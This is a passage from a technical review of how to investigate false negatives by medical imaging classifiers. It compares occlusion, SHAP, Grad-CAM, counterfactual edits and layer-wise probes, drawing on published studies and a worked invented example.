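It then moves the cover and repeats until it has tried the whole image. Jaheen used a window 12.5 mm wide, moved it in steps of 6 mm and blurred the tissue inside it. A large positive value means covering the region lowered the logit. For a miss, the negative values are at least as interesting, because they mark regions that lowered the logit when left uncovered. An investigator can check whether covering such a region raises the scan's score above the threshold.

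The result depends on what covers the region. A black square is unlike anything in the training data, and Sundararajan and colleagues point out that the score may change simply because the network has never seen such an image. Blurring looks more natural but can leave a large lesion partly visible. The size of the covered window also matters, because one much smaller than the lesion leaves most of the evidence in place.

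Moving a single window can also miss two regions that are each enough to keep the score low, because covering one leaves the other visible. The investigator would have to cover both at once, and the number of possible pairs grows quickly with the number of regions.

### SHAP

SHAP deals with such combinations by averaging over them. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took the idea from game theory, where Shapley values divide a payoff among players who earned it together. For feature i out of n, the value is

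φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here S ranges over every set of features that excludes i, and v(S) is the expected logit when only the features in S have their actual values. The formula gives the average change in the expected logit when feature i is revealed, taken over every order in which the features could be revealed.

SHAP and integrated gradients can disagree even on simple functions. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, with a baseline of 0 for both and actual values of 1 and 3. Integrated gradients attributes the whole output to the smaller input, while Shapley values attribute half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these answers "somewhat subjective". For a missed finding, two correct programs may therefore attribute the low score to different regions of the image.

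Images have too many features for an exact calculation. A 100 by 100 pixel image has 10,000 features, which can be ordered in 10,000 factorial ways. Practical versions use larger regions or a random sample. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026), Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria estimated each explanation from 100 samples, using 50 ordinary X-rays as the background that replaces missing features.

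The values add up to the scan's logit minus the expected logit, which *A k-additive Choquet integral-based approach to approximate the SHAP values* (2022) describes as the prediction to expect without knowing any of the features. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) stresses that Lundberg and Lee's uniqueness proof leaves open the choice of v, which affects the answer. Most scans in a random background are likely to be healthy, so the map shows how the missed case differs from a typical healthy patient. A background of detected cases is more useful for explaining a miss.

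If the invented classifier's three channel averages are the features and its two detected cases are the background, the missed case gets −0.45 for the pleural line, −0.8 for the drain and −0.2 for lung texture. These add up to −1.45, which is the missed case's logit minus the average logit of the detected cases. The absent drain gets the largest share here, but it got exactly zero when the attribution was computed on the missed scan alone, and it would get zero again if no patient in the background had a drain.

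### Class activation maps

A class activation map needs only one run of the network, whereas integrated gradients, occlusion and SHAP all need many. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) introduced the method for convolutional networks that end by averaging each channel over all positions.

Suppose the final grid has H × W cells. Let Aₖ(u, v) be the activation of channel k in cell (u, v), wₖ the weight of that channel for the disease, and b the bias. The classifier averages each channel, multiplies by the weights and adds the bias:

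z = Σₖ wₖ × [(1/HW) Σᵤᵥ Aₖ(u, v)] + b

The order of the two sums makes no difference to the result, so one can add up the channels within each cell first:

z − b = (1/HW) Σᵤᵥ M(u, v), where M(u, v) = Σₖ wₖ Aₖ(u, v)

M is the class activation map. Its values add up to HW(z − b), so two scans with the same logit have maps with the same total, even if one contains a single strong lesion and the other has faint patches everywhere. The map shows where the evidence was, but its total adds nothing about the amount of evidence that the score and margin don't already give.

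Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, extended the method to convolutional networks that end in other ways. Grad-CAM replaces the weight wₖ with αₖ, the average over all cells of the gradient ∂z/∂Aₖ(u, v), and then sets negative values to zero:

Grad-CAM(u, v) = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ Aₖ(u, v))

In a network that ends by averaging, each of these gradients equals wₖ/HW. Grad-CAM is then the class activation map divided by HW, with its negative values removed. Chapagai and colleagues checked this on eight X-rays, where the largest discrepancy was 0.000015, against a peak value of 31.25.

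Selvaraju and colleagues dropped the negative values because they wanted to show only what raised the score for a class, and they reasoned that the rest of the image probably belonged to other classes. This is sensible for photographs, where a map for "dog" can leave out the cat. But when a scan is classified as either diseased or normal, the other class is "normal", so in a false negative the discarded cells are the ones that counted towards the wrong answer.

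The maps are also coarse. *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training* (2020) describes a typical grid of 7 by 7 cells, each covering 32 by 32 pixels of the input. If the X-ray covers 40 cm of the patient, one cell is nearly 6 cm wide. Programs enlarge the grid smoothly to fit the scan, which makes it look more precise than it is.

### How a missed lesion can light up

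In the invented missed case, suppose the final grid has only four cells and the pneumothorax lies in one of them. The pleural-line channel has an activation of 2.4 in that cell and 0 elsewhere, so its average is 0.6, as before. The texture channel has an activation of 0 in that cell and 0.8 in each of the other three, so its average is also 0.6. The table compares each cell's contribution to the logit, M(u, v)/HW, with that in the detected case without a drain, assuming the detected case's channels have the same layout.

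| Scan | Lesion cell | Each of the other three cells | Bias | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed case | +1.8 | −0.2 | −1.5 | −0.3 |
| Detected case | +2.7 | −0.13 | −1.5 | +0.8 |
| Difference | −0.9 | −0.07 | 0 | −1.1 |

Grad-CAM keeps the 1.8 in the first scan and the 2.7 in the second and sets everything else to zero. Many programs then rescale each map so its brightest point has full colour, which makes the two maps identical. A radiologist looking at the missed case would see the pneumothorax highlighted exactly as in a detected case, with no indication of why the classifier returned "normal".

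The map leaves out the −0.6 from the other three cells. Covering all three with a neutral patch would raise the logit to +0.3, and the classifier would report the pneumothorax. The bias of −1.5 isn't part of any cell, so even a map with negative values leaves it out. Zhou and colleagues set the bias to zero because it made little difference to accuracy, but here it is larger in magnitude than the combined contribution of the three negative cells. The lesion cell's shortfall of 0.9 shows up only when this case is compared with a detected one.

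An investigator can recover much of this by drawing positive and negative values in different colours, using the same scale for every scan, and printing the bias and threshold beside the map. Selvaraju and colleagues also describe a version of Grad-CAM that reverses the sign of the gradient, which would highlight the three cells of normal lung texture in the missed case.

Selvaraju and colleagues imperceptibly altered a photograph of a dog and a cat so that the network gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999 and both animals probabilities near zero. The Grad-CAM heatmaps for "dog" and "cat" still marked the right animals. The researchers took this as a sign that Grad-CAM resists tampering. It also means that a heatmap can mark a lesion correctly even when the network gives the lesion a probability near zero.

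Papers that show heatmaps of real misses tend to interpret them informally. *Hybrid Ensemble of Segmentation-Assisted Classification and GBDT for Skin Cancer Detection* (2025) presents three malignant skin lesions that a classifier called benign, with attention maps overlaid. It links the misses to small size, pale colour and indistinct edges. This may well be right, but a dermatologist could have said the same without the maps. Testing it would require comparing these lesions with small, pale ones that the classifier caught.

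*Image-Domain Poisson-Perturbation Robustness of NCCT Slice Classification* (2026) shows Grad-CAM maps for two brain CT slices with stroke damage, each processed with and without a noise-removal step. The classifier missed the damage in one version of the first slice and both versions of the second. The paper states that the maps do not establish why the classifier missed it.

The maps may be even less helpful if the classifier barely responded to the lesion. In the examples in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI, most methods highlighted the lesion in a malignant case, but in a case with no lesion they highlighted different areas from one another. The maps may well be just as inconsistent when a classifier confidently misses a lesion.

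### How often heatmaps find the disease

Researchers have mostly tested heatmaps by checking whether they mark the disease, usually without separating detected cases from missed ones. *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020) tested eight methods on chest X-rays in which radiologists had outlined each pneumothorax and drawn boxes around each pneumonia. The study treated every pixel of a heatmap as a guess about whether that pixel lay inside the marked area, and scored the guesses by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect map.

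| What marks the area | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Worst heatmap method | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Best heatmap method | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| One average of all earlier outlines or boxes, used for every patient | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| A network trained to locate the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |

The third row is the strongest evidence against heatmaps. A single map of where pneumothoraces usually occur, used for every patient, did about as well as Grad-CAM and better than four of the other methods. Only XRAI beat it in both tasks, but XRAI's maps hardly changed when Arun and colleagues replaced the network's weights with random ones.

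The maps also varied between copies of the same network trained from different random starting weights. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the pneumothorax maps scored between 0.18 and 0.64, while networks trained to outline the disease scored 0.98. Some of this variation may reflect real differences between the copies, since two copies can reach the same output in different ways. Either way, a cause found in one copy's heatmap may not apply to another.

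Saporta and colleagues added a comparison with radiologists, using a set of Stanford X-rays that Chapagai and colleagues later reused. They made Grad-CAM maps for ten findings from an ensemble of 30 networks and tested them on 668 X-rays. Two radiologists outlined the findings, and three others independently marked the most representative point for each. A radiologist's point, or the brightest point of a Grad-CAM map, counted as a hit if it fell inside the outline. Grad-CAM's hit rate was lower than the radiologists' for nine of the ten findings. For an enlarged heart, which is big and always in the same place, the rates were close, at 90% and 97%. For lung lesions, Grad-CAM's hit rate was only 21.5%, against roughly 86% for the radiologists.

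Grad-CAM did worse on findings that were small, elongated or in several places. Its maps also overlapped the outlines less when the classifier gave the finding a lower probability, although the correlation was modest (0.285 across all ten findings). Misses have low probabilities by definition, so they are probably among the cases where the maps are least reliable, but Saporta and colleagues did not report misses separately.

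Jaheen later trained 15 classifiers to tell malignant from benign lesions on mammograms and made heatmaps for 1,345 images with cancer. The peak of the Grad-CAM map fell on or within 5 mm of the cancer in 44% of dense breasts and 58% of the others. Adjusting for differences between the cases removed about half of this gap, mainly because cancers in dense breasts more often appeared as calcium specks, which the maps located poorly.

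Jaheen also measured how much the classifiers used the lesion by filling it in from the surrounding tissue, recording how far the logit fell, and subtracting the average fall for patches of the same shape elsewhere in the breast. The result was 0.34 lower in dense breasts on the calibrated logit scale. This number could be more useful than a heatmap for a single miss, because a value near zero suggests that the classifier made little use of the lesion. Jaheen did not calculate it separately for misses, and the images exclude cancers that dense tissue had completely hidden from radiologists.

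A heatmap can miss the disease and still accurately show what the classifier relied on. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a classifier that has learned to recognise tumours by a small cross printed at the bottom of the X-ray. A map that correctly highlights the cross would look wrong to a doctor and fail every localization test. Poor localization can therefore come from the map or from the classifier, and localization benchmarks alone can't distinguish the two causes.

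### A test at three hospitals

In hospitals, a heatmap is supposed to help a reader notice that something has gone wrong. Chapagai and colleagues tested this in the study where sensitivity for edema fell sharply at a new hospital. They trained a convolutional network (DenseNet-121) and a vision transformer (ViT-B/16) on ChestX-ray14, then tested both on 25,554 X-rays from the training hospital, from Stanford, and from two hospitals in Hanoi, which they treated as one site. With up to 12 findings per X-ray, each network made 303,768 decisions.

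The peak of the convolutional network's Grad-CAM map fell inside the outline for 57.5% of the 520 Stanford findings that radiologists had also located, compared with 38.1% for the transformer and 88.8% for the radiologists. Results varied widely by finding. The convolutional network's maps located 96.4% of enlarged hearts at the training hospital but only 5.3% of pleural thickening in Hanoi.

The convolutional network's maps hit 54.1% of the 827 outlined findings at Stanford and 68.7% of those the network had detected, so they must have hit less than 54.1% of those it missed. The transformer showed the opposite pattern. Its maps hit 36.8% of all the findings but 15.1% of those it had detected, so they hit a larger share of the findings it missed than of those it detected.

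To test whether heatmaps reveal errors, Chapagai and colleagues needed a number that a hospital could compute without knowing the right answer. They measured how concentrated each map was on the chest:

E = (share of the map's total inside the chest) ÷ (share of the image that the chest occupies)

An even map scores 1. They then calculated a failure AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct decision has a higher value than a randomly chosen wrong one. As with an ordinary AUROC, 0.5 is no better than guessing. An AUROC below 0.5 means the number is still informative, but wrong decisions tend to have the higher values.

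Among reported findings, heatmap concentration barely distinguished false alarms from correct detections. At the training hospital, concentration had a failure AUROC of 0.484 for the convolutional network and 0.524 for the transformer, compared with 0.646 and 0.660 for the size of the margin. False alarms usually had maps that looked as plausible as those of correct detections.

The main test combined the margin with a second measure of confidence, the agreement between the outputs for an X-ray and its mirror image. Chapagai and colleagues fitted an error-detection rule with and without map concentration on half of the test patients at the training hospital, then applied both versions to the other half and to the new sites. Adding concentration never clearly improved error detection, and the confidence intervals rule out any gain above 0.011 for either reported or unreported findings. In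 Hanoi, it made the convolutional network's error detector worse for reported findings. At the training hospital, more concentrated maps were slightly more likely to accompany false alarms once confidence was taken into account, but in Hanoi they were more likely to accompany correct detections.

False negatives followed a different pattern. The table gives the failure AUROC among findings the classifiers did not report, so every error counted is a false negative.

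| | Training hospital | Stanford | Hanoi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, concentration | 0.351 | 0.300 | 0.221 |
| Convolutional network, margin | 0.830 | 0.697 | 0.842 |
| Transformer, concentration | 0.582 | 0.403 | 0.519 |
| Transformer, margin | 0.817 | 0.585 | 0.814 |

The convolutional network's values for concentration are all well below 0.5. In a random pair of one miss and one correct negative, the miss has the more concentrated map about 65% of the time at the training hospital, 70% at Stanford and 78% in Hanoi. Chapagai and colleagues call this the signature of a near miss, where the evidence for the finding is strong but falls short of the threshold. A healthy scan tends to have only weak, scattered positive values. In the invented case, the missed scan has a strong positive value at the lesion, but other contributions outweigh it.

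A near miss has a small margin, so the margin already identifies it. The margin was more accurate than concentration at the training hospital and in Hanoi, and about as accurate at Stanford once concentration's direction was reversed. Adding concentration under the original rule raised the failure AUROC for misses by at most 0.0018 for the convolutional network and at most 0.0076 for the transformer.

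The gains were larger when Chapagai and colleagues refitted the rule with labelled cases from each new site. For misses, the gain at Stanford was 0.030 for the convolutional network and 0.052 for the transformer, and in Hanoi it was 0.024 for the convolutional network. A concentrated map was a strong sign of a miss in the refitted rules but had almost no weight in the rule from the training hospital. A hospital would therefore need its own labelled cases to benefit, and Chapagai and colleagues think it would do better to use them to adjust the thresholds and confidence scores. They added the refitting after their planned analysis and describe it as exploratory.

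The evidence on misses is limited, despite the number of decisions studied. Chapagai and colleagues computed SHAP and LIME, a similar method, only for reported findings, so the results for misses come from Grad-CAM alone. For the transformer, Grad-CAM agreed poorly with the other two methods. Labels at the training hospital came from report text, so some of the 4,092 misses counted there for the convolutional network may have been correct negatives. The study did not test whether seeing the maps would have helped radiologists catch a miss.

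Concentration also can't distinguish a map centred on the lesion from one centred on the wrong lung, because it only records whether the positive evidence lies within the chest. Chapagai and colleagues wanted to detect unknown errors, whereas someone tracing a known miss can look directly at the lesion and compare its contribution with that of a lesion in a detected case. Chapagai and colleagues also kept only the positive values of each map, so they did not test whether the regions that lowered the score differ between misses and correct negatives.

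## What change to the image would have made the classifier see the disease?

A heatmap shows how much each part of a scan contributed to its score, but after a miss it is often more useful to know what evidence the scan lacked. A counterfactual image shows this with a copy of the missed scan, changed just enough for the classifier to report the disease. The difference between the two images is the proposed explanation.

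Finding such an image is an optimization problem:

minimise d(x, x′) + β × R(x′), subject to z(x′) > τ

Here x is the missed scan, x′ the edited copy, z the disease logit and τ the threshold. The distance d measures the size of the edit, R is a penalty for looking unlike a real scan, and β is the weight on that penalty.

The choice of distance can change the answer. Suppose we could edit the invented classifier's three channel averages directly. Its missed case has a logit of −0.3, which must rise to the threshold of 0. If d is the sum of the sizes of the changes, the smallest edit raises only the pleural-line average, by 0.1. If d is the ordinary straight-line distance, the smallest edit raises the pleural line by 0.064 and the drain by 0.043, and lowers lung texture by 0.021. Both edits make the pleural line clearer, but only the second adds a trace of a chest drain.

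A realism penalty would probably rule out a trace of a drain, because real drains are clearly visible. But it would allow a complete drain, which is common in X-rays of pneumothorax and would raise the logit to 1.3. A realistic edit can therefore still rely on a shortcut.

Without a realism penalty, the search tends to find an adversarial change, a scatter of pixel adjustments too small to see. Similar adjustments made a classifier label a photograph of a dog and a cat "airliner". To avoid this, most methods make the edit with a second network that has learned what real scans look like.

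### Editing a compressed copy of the scan

An early and simple version comes from Cohen, Brooks and colleagues (2021), in *Gifsplanation via Latent Shift*. They used an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which an encoder E compresses an X-ray into a shorter list of numbers, the code, and a decoder D rebuilds the X-ray from it. They trained it separately from the classifier, so it works with any classifier that provides gradients. With f as the classifier's output for a finding, the steps are:

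h = E(x)

h′ = h + λ × ∂f(D(h))/∂h

x′ = D(h′)

The gradient gives the direction in which to change the code to raise the output, and λ sets the size of the change. A negative λ removes the finding instead. Cohen and colleagues made images for a range of λ values and joined them into a short video in which, for example, the heart grows or shrinks.

The autoencoder alters the scan even when λ is zero and no edit is applied. Cohen and colleagues ran three classifiers on X-rays and on unedited reconstructions of them. The average output was lower on the reconstructions, by 0.12 for X-rays with the finding and by 0.04 for those without it. For one classifier, the average output for enlarged hearts fell from 0.53 to 0.40. Reconstruction alone could turn a detection into a miss, so an investigator should run the classifier on the unedited reconstruction before attributing a change in output to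 the edit.

The size of the code also matters. With a long code, the edits were scattered spots that did not clearly change the disease, while a very short code made the decoder lose small features such as the ribs.

Cohen and colleagues reported that radiological findings were clearest when the video removed them, so they let the classifier's output fall by 30% but rise by only 5%. Explaining a miss requires raising the output. Their test with two radiologists used 240 positive predictions, half of them false alarms, so it doesn't show whether the videos help explain misses.

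Other teams have edited images with generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network generates images and a second is trained to distinguish them from real ones. Murtaza (2026), in *Seeing What Shouldn't Be There*, notes that one scan can have many counterparts in the other class, and that a generator with too few constraints may produce irrelevant differences. *TACE* (2024) describes a recurring example, in which the edit changes the shape of the whole organ as well as the region of interest.

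### Editing with a diffusion model

Newer methods mostly use diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images a little at a time. Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues (2025), in *Development and validation of an AI algorithm*, used one to add signs of diabetic retinopathy (damage to the retina's blood vessels caused by diabetes) to photographs of the retina. Their program adds noise to a photograph, but only halfway to pure noise, to limit how far the result can drift from the original. It then removes the noise in steps. At each step, the classifier's gradient moves the image towards "diseased", while a distance penalty keeps it close to the original.

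The weight of that penalty determines how much disease appears. Ilanchezian and colleagues edited 73 photographs that the classifier had correctly called normal. At a weight of 0.7, all but three changed class, and the edited images showed a few small lesions. At 0.3, all 73 changed class and the lesions were sharper and more numerous. At 0.2, the program also redrew blood vessels. The team chose 0.5, partly by eye. The amount of disease in the edited image is therefore a poor measure of how much evidence the original lacked.

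The edits looked realistic enough that ten ophthalmologists and AI researchers, asked to pick out the edited photograph from sets of three, succeeded 36% of the time, compared with 33% by guessing. This realism came partly from a second classifier. When the ordinary classifier alone guided the edits, the lesions added to healthy photographs were hardly noticeable, so Ilanchezian and colleagues trained another classifier to resist adversarial changes. Its gradients produced clearer lesions, but its balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) was 74%, compared with 81% for the ordinary one. The final method adjusts the second classifier's gradient to stay close in direction to the ordinary classifier's.

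This compromise is reasonable for teaching students or patients, the main use Ilanchezian and colleagues had in mind. It is more of a problem for tracing a miss, because some of the lesions in the edited image may reflect what the second classifier responds to. The experiments on adding disease also began with correct negatives, so they don't show how well the method works on misses.

Earlier diffusion methods made changes all over the image, so *MaskDiME* (2026) confines the edit to regions picked out by the classifier's gradients. This could leave out a missed lesion, since the gradient can be close to zero where the classifier failed to respond. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026) builds the classifier into the generator, to avoid relying on a separate classifier that has to work reliably on noisy images. This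 seems less useful for explaining a miss by an existing classifier.

### Borrowing pixel values from detected cases

Kelly and colleagues have a more basic objection, which is that a generator explains one black box with another. If the edited image contains a new bright spot, it is hard to tell whether the classifier needed it or the generator tends to draw it. Their method uses no generator. It takes pixel values from images that the classifier called positive and works as follows:

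1. In advance, a tool called ReX analyses the training images that the classifier called positive. It covers parts of each image in many combinations, subdivides the parts that matter, and extracts a small set of pixels that is sufficient for the positive decision. In the stricter version, a "complete" explanation, covering those pixels must also change the decision.
2. Given a scan that the classifier called negative, the program finds the positive image closest to it in pixel values.
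3. It lists the brightness values inside that image's explanation, in order and without duplicates.
4. It places a small rectangle on the negative scan, at the position of the explanation in the positive image, and moves each pixel in the rectangle one step towards the nearest value on the list.
5. It runs the classifier. If the decision is still negative, it takes larger steps until the scan has changed by more than a set limit, then starts again with a larger rectangle.
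6. Once the decision changes, it can smooth the edges of the patch. If no combination works, it returns nothing.

The program copies brightness values but not shapes, so the patch may not look like a tumour. By default, the patch's position also comes from another patient. If the patch landed on the wrong side of the brain, it would show one way to get a positive result but very little about why the classifier missed the tumour. A clinician can choose the position instead, and the obvious choice for a known miss is the lesion's location.

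Kelly and colleagues tested the method on two existing classifiers. The first detects tumours in brain MRI slices from 110 patients with low-grade glioma, and it classified 560 test slices as negative. The second distinguishes malignant from benign skin lesions, and it classified 277 images as negative. The table gives results for complete explanations, which worked best at small distances. LPIPS measures distance with a trained network and roughly follows human judgements of similarity, while SSIM compares local brightness, contrast and structure. Both distances are zero for identical images.

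| Images | Called negative | Decision changed | LPIPS limit | SSIM distance limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain MRI | 560 | 85% | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Skin lesions | 277 | 67% | 0.48 | 0.21 |

At these limits the method did better than pasting in the other image's explanation, a diffusion model, and the GAN from *GANterfactual* (Mertes, Huber and colleagues, 2022). With looser limits, all three alternatives changed more of the skin decisions, but they altered the images heavily, and in the published examples pasting replaced the entire lesion. The GAN's images also resembled one another so closely that Kelly and colleagues think it had learned a single shortcut. The comparison somewhat favours their method, because it scores closeness to the original image and their program is designed to make small local edits.

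Kelly and colleagues report success rates for true and false negatives combined, reasoning that a clinician who wants an explanation doesn't yet know which kind of negative it is. They show a small edit changing the decision on one missed brain tumour, but they don't report how often the method worked on such scans. Misses might be easier to change than correct negatives because some lie close to the threshold. Separate rates would be useful because if healthy slices changed class as readily as slices with missed tumours, the edits would have little to do with the tumours.

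Kelly and colleagues accept that their edits may not look like disease. They argue that the edits don't need to be realistic, because an audit examines the classifier's decision rather than the pathology. An auditor wants to find faults such as a classifier reporting a tumour after a small, medically meaningless change.

The reply is sound for an audit, but it isn't enough to explain a miss. Adversarial changes can fool many networks, even on scans they classify correctly, so finding a meaningless edit that corrects a miss doesn't show that the edit's absence caused it. One check is to put patches of the same size and brightness elsewhere on the scan. If many of them also change the decision, the classifier is fragile, and the first patch's effect isn't evidence of anything specific about the lesion.

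### Strengthening the lesion itself

When the lesion's position is known, an investigator can edit the lesion without changing the rest of the image. In *Robust Multicentre Detection and Classification of Colorectal Liver Metastases on CT*, the model found 30.0% of the smallest quarter of lesions and 98.3% of the largest quarter. Size may not explain the whole difference, because large metastases may also have higher contrast or lie where they are easier to detect. Changing the size, contrast and location of the same lesion one at a time separates their effects.

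For contrast, the edit inside the lesion's outline can be as simple as

x′ = b + c × (x − b)

where b is an estimate of how the tissue would look without the lesion. Setting c to 1 leaves the scan unchanged, 0 erases the lesion's contrast, and 2 doubles it. The investigator raises c in small steps and records the logit each time, which gives a dose-response curve like those used to test drugs. If the invented classifier's pleural-line average rises in proportion to contrast, the missed case reaches the threshold at c = 1.17. The pleural line would have needed about 17% more contrast, which is easier for a radiologist to interpret than a logit of −0.3.

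*Model-based image restoration targeting higher-dose digital mammography* describes a similar procedure with human readers. The researchers inserted clusters of calcium specks into 100 mammograms at contrasts from 20% down to 1%. Each cluster stayed in the same place, so only its contrast varied, and they could estimate the faintest cluster each reader could detect. Running a classifier on the same series would show whether it needs more contrast than a radiologist does.

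Contrast is only one form of evidence, however. *Simulated diagnostic performance of low-field MRI* reduced the contrast of brain tumours in steps. AUROC was 0.972 at full contrast, 0.943 at 60% and 0.905 at 40%, but still 0.874 when the tumours were as bright as the tissue around them. Large tumours push the surrounding brain out of shape, and this remained visible. So if changing a lesion's contrast has little effect on a classifier's output, that doesn't prove the classifier ignores the lesion.

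Size is harder to edit because the surrounding tissue has to be moved too. Sizikova, Saharkhiz and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge-based in silico models and dataset*, avoid this problem by simulating the patient as well as the scan. Their team at the US Food and Drug Administration generated digital breasts, inserted masses with radii of 5, 7 or 9 mm and three densities, and simulated the X-rays. Networks detected larger and denser masses more easily. A network trained on 410 real mammograms showed similar trends, although it did worse overall on the simulated images. These results are AUROCs for groups of 50 test images, so they describe a classifier's general response to size and density. They can't explain a miss in a real patient because the simulation doesn't reproduce that patient's breast.

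Generative models may eventually be able to insert lesions of chosen sizes into a real scan. *Controllable Lung Nodule Synthesis via Histogram-Regularized Latent Diffusion Models* (2026) describes one that makes lung nodules of a given type and size. An expert radiologist who viewed nodules within the surrounding lung mistook 22 of 50 synthetic ones for real and 22 of 50 real ones for synthetic.

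A larger lesion can also compensate for a problem unrelated to the disease. CT scanners produce a stack of slices, and a nodule's position relative to them can affect whether a detector finds it. *Reconstruction Interval Z-Phase Dependence of AI Detection Sensitivity* (2026) found that with slices 5 mm apart, a detector's sensitivity varied by up to 17.6 percentage points depending on that position. The effect appeared only when the slices were far apart relative to the nodule's size. A nodule missed for this reason might have been caught if it had been larger or if the slices had fallen a few millimetres away. An investigator with access to the original scanner data should test both changes.

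The tissue around the lesion needs testing too. *Explainable AI for computational pathology identifies model limitations and tissue biomarkers* (2024) introduces HIPPO, a method that modifies patches of tissue in microscope slide images and reruns the classifier. It showed that classifiers for the spread of breast cancer may miss small tumours and that tissue without tumour can mislead them. If removing healthy tissue from a missed slide makes the classifier report cancer, then changing that tissue could have prevented the miss without any change to the lesion.

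### What a changed decision can show

Several different edits often work on the same scan, as in the invented missed case, but a search that stops at the first success returns only one. Thiagarajan, Thopalli and colleagues warn that the search is especially prone to irrelevant changes when the classifier's probabilities are poorly calibrated, meaning that they don't match how often it is right (*Training calibration-based counterfactual explainers for deep learning models in medical image analysis*, 2022). It is safer to run the search several times with different distances and starting settings, and to report all the edits that work.

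When a generator made the edit, the investigator can cut out the changed lesion and paste it into the original scan. If the classifier still reports the disease, the change at the lesion was enough. If it doesn't, the decision depended at least partly on changes elsewhere, or on how the lesion blended into its surroundings.

A successful edit shows that this classifier would have reported the disease on this scan with that change. If a modest increase in the lesion's contrast is enough, and similar changes elsewhere have no effect, the classifier probably responded to the lesion but too weakly. The same edit may not correct other misses. An edited image also isn't evidence that a patient has the disease, since these methods can make the classifier report disease on a healthy scan too.

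Even a clear result doesn't show where in the network the response to the lesion was too weak. Comparing the missed scan with its edited copy is a good way to investigate this, because the two can be identical outside the lesion.

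## At which layer is the evidence lost?

To find where a missed lesion stopped influencing the output, an investigator should start before the first layer, because software usually shrinks a scan before the network processes it.

### Detail lost in resizing

Suppose a mammogram has 3,328 rows of pixels, each 0.07 mm high, and the classifier accepts images with 224 rows. Shrinking the mammogram by a factor of about 15 in each direction makes each pixel 1.04 mm high. A round calcium speck 0.3 mm across spanned about four pixels in each direction in the original image, but now covers 6.5% of the area of one pixel.

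If the software averages the pixels it merges, a speck 20% brighter than the surrounding tissue makes its new pixel only 1.3% brighter. Some software instead keeps one pixel from each block and discards the rest. The speck then has about a 6.5% chance of staying at full brightness, and otherwise it disappears.

No layer can recover a speck that resizing has erased. To check for this, an investigator can digitally remove the specks from a copy of the mammogram and shrink both versions. If the two shrunken images differ by less than the ordinary noise, the evidence was probably gone before the first layer.

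Kale and Bajwa (2026), in *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models*, tested models that give text answers to written questions about images. One of them, Qwen2.5-VL, detected none of 100 pneumothoraces, whether the X-rays were 512 pixels wide or the original 1,024, so resizing alone can't explain those misses.

### Training a probe on each layer

If the evidence survives resizing, a linear probe can help show how far into the network it remains readable. A probe is a small classifier that predicts the disease from the activations of a single layer. The procedure is:

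1. Run the network on diseased and healthy scans and store the activations h of one layer.
2. Train the probe, p = σ(w · h + b), to predict the disease from h, without changing the network. Here w and b are the probe's own weights and bias, and σ is the formula that turns a logit into a probability.
3. Set the probe's threshold on other healthy scans, for example so that it flags 5% of them.
4. Apply the probe to misses from patients whose scans played no part in training it.
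5. Repeat for every layer.

*Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) summarises an early study in which Alain and Bengio trained such probes on convolutional networks and found that classes became easier to separate with depth. False negatives may show a different pattern.

| Share of misses the probe flags | Likely reading | What else could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Low at every layer | The network never extracted the finding | The probe is too simple, or averaging over the image has diluted a small lesion |
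| High in early layers, low in later ones | Later layers discarded the finding | The information is still there in a form the probe can't read |
| High up to the last layer | The output made little use of the finding | The probe reads something that accompanies the disease, such as a chest drain |

The last pattern has a simple remedy in an ordinary classifier, which is to change the final weights. The classifier's final step is a linear function of the last layer, so if a linear probe on that layer detects the missed cases without raising many more false alarms, different final weights would have detected them too. A vision-language model has more ways to fail like this, because it has to turn its internal state into a written answer.

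Probes can score low at every layer even when the scan contains the evidence. *Multi-Granularity 3D Kidney Lesion Characterization from CT Volumes* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.605 for probes on the best layer of a network before it was trained for the task. Training the whole network for the task raised the AUROC to 0.840, so the scans contained more evidence than the probes detected. A more complex probe might detect more, but its accuracy would then partly reflect the power of the probe, as *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* points out.

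A drop in probe accuracy at one layer can also be misleading, because the evidence may still be there. In *Lost in the Hype*, Zhu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained probes on every layer of 14 medical vision-language models, using breast ultrasound, chest CT and chest X-rays. Accuracy sometimes fell sharply where the image information entered the language part of the model, then recovered in later layers. Those later layers had no other access to the image, so the information must have been present where accuracy fell. The probes, small two-layer networks rather than linear ones, failed to decode it there.

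### Probing a model that missed every pneumothorax

Kale and Bajwa probed misses directly, which is unusual. They ran several models on 432 X-rays with a pneumothorax and 432 without, all from ChestX-ray14. Qwen2.5-VL and HuatuoGPT-Vision output "no" for all 864, so every diseased scan was a miss. They then trained probes to separate the diseased scans from the healthy ones and tested each probe on patients it had not been trained on.

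In a repeat of the test on SIIM-ACR, a collection in which radiologists outlined each pneumothorax, the same two models again detected none. In the table, the "answer score" is the model's preference for "yes" over "no", and the last three columns give AUROC.

| Model | Detected in ChestX-ray14 | Answer score, ChestX-ray14 | Last-layer probe, ChestX-ray14 | Last-layer probe, SIIM-ACR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
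| Lingshu | 67% | 0.841 | 0.786 | 0.851 |
| MedGemma | 38% | 0.795 | 0.819 | 0.891 |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision | 0% | 0.641 | 0.613 | 0.746 |
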